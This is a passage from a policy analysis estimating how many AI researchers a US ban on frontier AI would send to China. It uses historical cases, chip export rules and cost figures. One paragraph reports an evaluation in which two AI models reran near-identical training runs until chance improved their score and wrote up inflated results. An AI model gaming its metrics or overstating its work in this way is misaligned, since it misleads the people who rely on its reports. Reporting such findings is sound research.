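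The program also depended on Russia's permission. Four biological institutes under the Defense Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the center could not reach their scientists. In August 2010 President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal. Russia's ambassador in Washington said the mission "has been accomplished", but officials also worried about espionage, and Schweitzer thinks the decisive problem was that no senior government official wanted to defend the center. The Moscow office closed in 2015, and the organization moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

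Defenders could answer that the center operated through the years of greatest need, and that no Western program could have entered these laboratories without Russian consent. But the contacts did not last. According to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026), Russia now regularly prosecutes scientists for treason over publishing internationally or working with foreign colleagues.

### Poor scientists and rich ones

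Soviet weapons scientists were cheap to keep because they were poor. An extra $20 a day could make a large difference to a physicist's household budget, but it would make none to AI researchers who earn at least hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. In the earlier invented example, a researcher gained $150,000 a year by moving abroad. Matching that for 2,000 people would cost $300 million a year, more than the Moscow center had received for projects in its first seven years. The US government could afford this, but it would have to justify paying rich people, most of whom would have stayed anyway.

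The scientists also had few other places to go. Most had spent their careers in state institutes, some in closed cities left off maps, and many had little contact with foreign employers. The hostile states Ball and Gerber asked about were poor or isolated, and working for them carried a stigma. Frontier AI researchers have international reputations or colleagues who do, and companies in several countries compete to hire them. The low emigration of Russian weapons scientists is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers would stay.

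In other respects AI researchers would be easier to keep. Unlike a specialist in weaponizing anthrax, most of them could change topic without a grant. The United States could also pay researchers living there without another government's consent, and check their work more easily than auditors could in Russia. But Russia's economy eventually recovered, and its institutes could pay their staff again. Under a ban, the frontier jobs would not come back until the government lifted it, so the payments might have to continue until then.

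## What the cases imply for a ban on frontier AI

No government in the past cases outlawed a thriving, well-paid field that other countries went on developing. Each case differs from a ban on frontier AI in its own way, but together they put rough limits on some of the numbers that determine how much a rival would gain.

| Case | Restriction | Legal alternatives at home | People affected | Observed moves abroad | Destinations |
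|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell policy, 2001–2009 | Funding limit | Private and state money, approved cell lines | University biologists | A few famous people, and a brief, uncertain rise around 2003 | Britain, Singapore |
| German stem cell laws, from 1991 | Ban on the work, with some liability for work abroad | Animal and adult cells, approved imports | A small, new field | Some individuals, never counted | Britain and several others |
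| Nikos Logothetis, 2014–2020 | No legal ban, but a hostile campaign and a temporary bar by his employer | Rodent research until 2018 | One laboratory | Logothetis and some colleagues | China |
| China Initiative, 2018–2022 | Prosecutions, with no limit on research | All research | Chinese-origin academics | 1,490 moves to China in 2021, about 25 to 150 above the earlier trend | China for two-thirds of all leavers |
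| US grant cuts, 2025 | Broad funding limit | Other funders, industry | Scientists who relied on federal grants | Share of new physics PhDs abroad up 13 points for non-citizens in one year and 7 for citizens in two | Not recorded |
| H-1B limits, from 2004 | Limit on hiring foreigners | Hiring Americans | US multinationals | 0.4 hires abroad per refused visa | China, India, Canada |
| US chip rule, 2022 | Rule that binds the person | Any other work | Americans supporting Chinese chip factories | Withdrawals from Chinese companies, never counted | Not recorded |
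| Soviet collapse, 1991 | No ban, but the state ran out of money | Western grants, business | Weapons scientists and most other researchers | About 0.2 percent of science staff a year | Few known moves to hostile states |

China's travel limits on AI staff are missing from the table because nobody has counted their effect.

### Common features and differences

In every case with data on emigration, most of the affected researchers stayed in their country. They changed topic, found other funding or left science. Research usually fell by more than emigration could explain. American stem cell papers dropped more than a third below the expected level, although few biologists left the country. Many scientists who feared the China Initiative wanted to avoid federal grants but kept their jobs.

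People who had to find a new job anyway, such as new physics PhDs and the junior members of Hescheler's laboratory in Cologne, were the most likely to leave. A ban on frontier AI would make many experienced people look for new jobs at once. Of the cases in the table, only the Soviet collapse did anything similar.

Where researchers went depended on their personal ties and on who made them an offer. Pedersen went to Cambridge, where he had spent a sabbatical, and Logothetis went to a country that was already building an institute for his kind of work. An American engineer with no links to China would probably try London before Beijing.

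The cases differ most in what people could still do at home. Under Bush's policy, a biologist could run the same experiments with a donor's money. Soviet weapons scientists had lost most of their funding, but few foreign employers wanted them. Private funding and weak foreign demand kept emigration down in these two cases, and neither would apply to frontier AI researchers under a ban. The low emigration figures are therefore closer to a lower bound than to a forecast. However, AI researchers can switch to permitted work more easily than an embryologist or an anthrax specialist could, and those who want to continue frontier work abroad need equipment that very few employers own.

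### An estimate from the 2025 conference sample

The gain to a rival is the product of five factors:

*gain = people affected × share who leave × share of leavers who go to the rival × share admitted to frontier work × value added per person*

The 2025 conference sample included 3,514 authors working in the United States, of whom about 1,250, or 36 percent, were of Chinese origin. In the 2019 cohort, 13 percent of researchers in this group left the United States within six years, and ten of the 13 who left went to China. The table applies these rates to the 2025 group, then repeats the calculation with five times as many departures.

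| Factor | Ordinary rate | Fivefold rise | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,250 | 1,250 | Counted, but assumes that the ban affects all of them |
| Share who leave within six years | 13% | 65% | Measured for the 2019 cohort; the rise is an assumption |
| Share of leavers who go to China | 77% | 77% | Measured for the 2019 cohort; assumed not to change |
| Share admitted to frontier work | 100% | 100% | Assumption |
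| Value per person | One average author | One average author | Assumption |
| **Gain to China** | **125 authors** | **625 authors** | |
| Compared with the 4,174 authors already there | 3% | 15% | |

In the last column, 125 people would leave even without a ban, so the ban itself adds 500 departures, or 12 percent. That result depends on an extreme assumption. The largest proportional rise in the cases was among US citizens with new physics PhDs, whose share living abroad rose from 5 to almost 12 percent in two years. However, their work had not become illegal.

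The ordinary departure rate may be out of date. In September 2026, Times Higher Education described Chinese researchers as leaving the United States by the thousands, part of a trend that has been speeding up since the 2010s. If departures would have doubled anyway, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the doubling to the ban.

The calculation leaves out the 2,264 authors in the United States who are not of Chinese origin. In the whole sample, only 118 of the 4,377 authors not of Chinese origin, or 2.7 percent, work in China. If a ban led the same share of the 2,264 to move there, it would add about 61 people.

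Treating every conference author as affected is probably a larger source of error. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the authors' research includes making models smaller, cheaper and easier to adapt, as well as more capable. Much of this work could remain legal under a ban that applied only to the largest training runs. If the ban affected a fifth of these authors, the 500 would fall to 100.

The 500 is small compared with China's own growth in authors. The sample covers 40 percent of the conference, so 500 people in it correspond to about 1,250 in total. The number of authors working in China rose from roughly 3,400 in 2022 to 10,400 in 2025, or about 2,300 a year. Even the fivefold rise would therefore bring China, over six years, only about as many authors as it added every six or seven months between 2022 and 2025. Part of that increase came from the growth of the conference itself, so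 the comparison somewhat overstates China's growth. But a broader count supports the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) cites an estimate by the research-data company Digital Science that China has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States has 14,000.

### The estimate for frontier laboratory staff

Counting average authors makes sense only if the rival country is short of them, and China is not. A better estimate would start with the people who build the largest models, but the data on them are much worse. The next table uses the same hypothetical group of 2,000 restricted people, on the assumption that only those of Chinese origin would go to China.

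| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Invented |
| Share of Chinese origin | 15% | 35% | 50% | GPT-5 credits, conference authors and Meta's leaked list |
| Share who leave because of the ban | 10% | 25% | 50% | Guess |
| Share of leavers who go to China | 50% | 80% | 80% | Guess, near the 2019 cohort in the last two columns |
| Share admitted to frontier work | 30% | 50% | 80% | Guess |
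| **People who join frontier work in China** | **5** | **70** | **320** | |

The high result is about 70 times the low one, although none of the individual guesses looks absurd. Any single confident estimate of how many researchers a ban would send to China therefore depends mostly on which assumptions were chosen. The five researchers in the low case are too few to worry about unless one of them is exceptional, while the high case would be enough to staff a new laboratory.

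The outcome depends more on chance because a few exceptional people can have a large effect. Suppose 2 percent of frontier staff are leaders who could set the direction of a whole model program, and they are as likely to move as anyone else. The chance that at least one leader goes to China is then about 10 percent in the low case, 76 percent in the middle case and nearly 100 percent in the high case. The share of leaders among people who move may be higher than 2 percent. Of the ten members of the 2019 cohort who went to China, two founded companies and two more took leading jobs at large ones.

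At least two leaders have already moved from Western to Chinese AI companies without a ban. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic research on AI models. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* overlooks these moves when it states that no high-profile ones have been publicly reported. ByteDance and Tencent were also hiring many other people and buying chips, so their later progress cannot show how much either man contributed.

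Researchers who move must also gain admission to frontier work, and even a famous arrival may get generous funding for something else instead. The Australian article gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020 to lead a lavishly funded institute for general AI. Zhu has long criticized the approach of training ever larger language models, so his move did little to help Chinese companies train them.

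### How much knowledge moves with a person

Some valuable knowledge spreads without anyone emigrating. 凤凰网 reports that He Kaiming and his colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing invented residual networks, a way of connecting the layers of a neural network that makes very deep networks trainable. Nearly all generative AI models now use them. He later moved to the United States and holds a tenured post at MIT, but American laboratories could use the method before he moved because he had published it.

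Chinese companies can also learn from American models directly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using the technique more widely, which could undercut American limits on chip sales. A ban would eventually close this channel, because once the United States stopped building better models, Chinese developers would soon have little left to copy. A ban could therefore increase the knowledge that reaches China through people but reduce what reaches it through models.

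A person can add tacit knowledge, such as which training methods failed, how to mix the data, and what to do when a run on thousands of chips becomes unstable. There is fairly good evidence that such knowledge moves with people. Chinese scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee produced work that earned about 15 percent more citations three years later, and Chinese AI companies pay high salaries to people who know the "recipe". But three years is a long time in AI, and some of the recipe may not work on other chips or at another scale.

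The knowledge is also divided among many people. One engineer knows how to filter the data, another knows how to keep the chips busy, and a third knows how to train the finished model to follow instructions. A single recruit brings only one part of this knowledge, but ten people from the same project might rebuild most of it. The restricting country therefore loses much more when a whole team leaves than when the same number of people leave unrelated projects, and its government has good reason to watch companies that hire in groups.

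This transfer could save only a limited amount of time. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese models as following closely behind each leading American release. Suppose that when a ban takes effect, the best Chinese laboratory is nine months behind, counting American companies' unreleased progress. If the new arrivals told it everything their former employers knew, it would save at most about nine months, and only once. After that it would have to discover the next steps itself, though the new arrivals would still be able researchers and might help.

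A ban would also make departing engineers' knowledge go out of date more slowly. An engineer who leaves an American laboratory in January has somewhat outdated knowledge by summer, because American laboratories keep advancing. If a ban stopped those laboratories, that knowledge would stay ahead of China's until Chinese researchers caught up. A cooling-off period, during which a former employee may not join a competitor, would therefore work less well under a unilateral ban than in ordinary competition.

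### Chips as a limit on newcomers

Chinese laboratories have many researchers and too few advanced chips, which is a serious handicap for an ordinary newcomer. If a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments and 200 researchers, each can use 50 on average. If it hires 50 more researchers, the average falls to 40. The laboratory may still benefit from their ideas, but the new researchers compete with existing staff for the chips to test them.

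A shortage of chips can make some recruits less useful, but it makes researchers who can improve training efficiency more valuable. Someone who makes training 10 percent more efficient gives a laboratory with 10,000 chips the equivalent of 1,000 more, which the laboratory may value highly if it cannot buy them. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. The absolute gain from a 10 percent improvement is still larger for a laboratory with 100,000 chips, which would get the equivalent of 10,000 more.

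The shortage worsened in November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using remote access through third countries to get around existing restrictions.

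Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, these would need a little over a year to complete the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. Leading laboratories use tens of thousands of chips and take months.

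Data centers cannot easily avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up the chips at all sites that operate as one network. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies.

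According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. Z.AI wanted to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until at least the first quarter of 2027, partly because of better defenses against distillation. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope to get the rule relaxed. But a delay of six months per release is comparable to the most time a group of American engineers might save a laboratory by explaining what they know.

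The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same pressure on Chinese firms from limited access to chips and American models. That pressure could ease, because it depends on American policy and on what Chinese chipmakers can produce. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them. A government that banned frontier AI at home but kept allowing such chips to be sold to China would make every researcher who moved there more valuable.

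Whether the remote-access rule applies depends on where a company is headquartered, not on who works for it. An American-trained researcher who joined Moonshot's office in Singapore would face the same limit as one in Beijing. If the researcher instead joined a Gulf-based company with enough chips, the limit on Chinese customers would not apply.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI researchers, which could make each researcher who moves either less or more valuable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper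 describing the human method.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to the human one. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and for equal training time the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a person had to check everything. Newer models that already knew about the human method also failed to match it fully, which suggests that they had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

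Evidence from inside Anthropic nevertheless suggests that AI already helps human researchers a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already reached the level of acceleration that its safety policy calls dramatic. This is compatible with Owen and Bye's results, since AI can speed up a research team considerably without being able to replace it.

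A researcher who works twice as fast in San Francisco because of an internal model might lose much of that advantage after moving to Hangzhou, where the best available model is likely to be weaker. As Chinese models improve, they will also do more of the routine engineering that a foreign recruit might have done. Both effects make ordinary staff who move less valuable.

The effect could be the opposite for a few people. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, one person with excellent judgment can direct work that once needed a large team. China would then gain more from recruiting that person than it would have in 2023. This extra gain would last only until AI systems had better judgment than that person on long projects.

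Automated researchers also need chips. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that even if agents overcome their present lack of creativity and judgment, limits on computing power could still slow progress. In a country short of chips, those used to run AI researchers are unavailable for the experiments these researchers design. Automation would therefore make China's access to chips more important relative to its access to human researchers.

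Faster progress also makes six years too long a period over which to judge a ban. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If departures in the fivefold case were spread evenly over the six years, only about 104 of the 625 researchers would reach China in the first year. But many would leave early, because a ban would end their jobs all at once. Measures to keep researchers would therefore have to be ready on the day the ban took effect.

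### How the design of a ban changes the result

In the middle case above, 175 of the 700 restricted researchers of Chinese origin leave, 140 of them go to China, and 70 join frontier work there. Suppose that 35 of the 175 leave only because their visas run out, as in the earlier example, and the other 140 choose to leave. The table shows how the result changes under several designs. Its numbers rest on guesses, but it shows which factor each measure affects.

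| Design | Assumed effect | People who join frontier work in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | None | 70 |
| Allies adopt the same ban | Half of the 35 who would have gone elsewhere stay, and half go to China | About 80 |
| Permitted AI work at home | Half as many people choose to leave | 42 |
| Secure residence | Nobody leaves because of a visa | 56 |
| Permitted work and secure residence | Both effects | 28 |
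| Retention grants | Half as many people choose to leave | 42 |

Most researchers who are not Chinese would go to an allied country if they went anywhere, and a ban joined by allies would remove the reason to move there. Allies also make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips, so their cooperation could limit what researchers who moved to China were able to do there. A shared ban might send slightly more people to China, because those determined to continue frontier work could no longer do it in London or Toronto, but this is a weak argument against including allies. Allies could reduce the diversion by offering residence to restricted researchers who agreed to do permitted work.

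Allowing some AI work to continue at home is probably the most efficient way to keep researchers from leaving, since in most of the past cases people with an acceptable alternative took it. A ban defined by the size of the training run would leave researchers free to build small models for medicine, engineering or safety testing. The broad list of forbidden characteristics in the Sanders-Casar bill could permit much less. However, methods that improve small models often improve large ones too, so a government that permitted more work would keep more of its researchers but also allow more of the progress it wanted to stop.

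Secure residence would prevent fewer departures in this example, but it costs almost nothing, has no obvious drawback for security, and would help people who already want to stay. The Trump administration is moving the other way. It wants to end the grace period for dismissed H-1B workers, and Stan reports that it has also proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas.

Congress could also offer green cards to restricted researchers who agreed not to join a frontier project abroad for two years. As permanent residents, they would be covered by any rule that applied to US persons abroad. Some would refuse the offer, and the agreement would be hard to enforce against someone who had moved to Beijing. But those who accepted would have a secure home in the United States and so a reason to stay.

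Paying grants of $150,000 a year to all 2,000 people for six years would cost the government $1.8 billion. If the grants kept 28 people from joining frontier work in China, as in the table, that would be about $64 million for each of the 28. That seems far too much for an ordinary engineer, though Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers more. The government could save most of the money by paying only people who had recently held important roles in the largest training runs. It should not select them by ethnicity or national origin, because that would repeat the mistake of the China Initiative and might drive away the people it wanted to keep.

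The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends better research funding and an AI visa shared by Australia, Britain and the United States. It also suggests repayment clauses and cooling-off periods for people whose training the public has paid for. The funding and the visa would suit a ban because both give researchers somewhere else to go. Repayment clauses fit a ban badly because private companies paid for most of the experience that matters at the frontier, and a researcher who had just lost a job because of a new law would have good reason to resent being charged for leaving.
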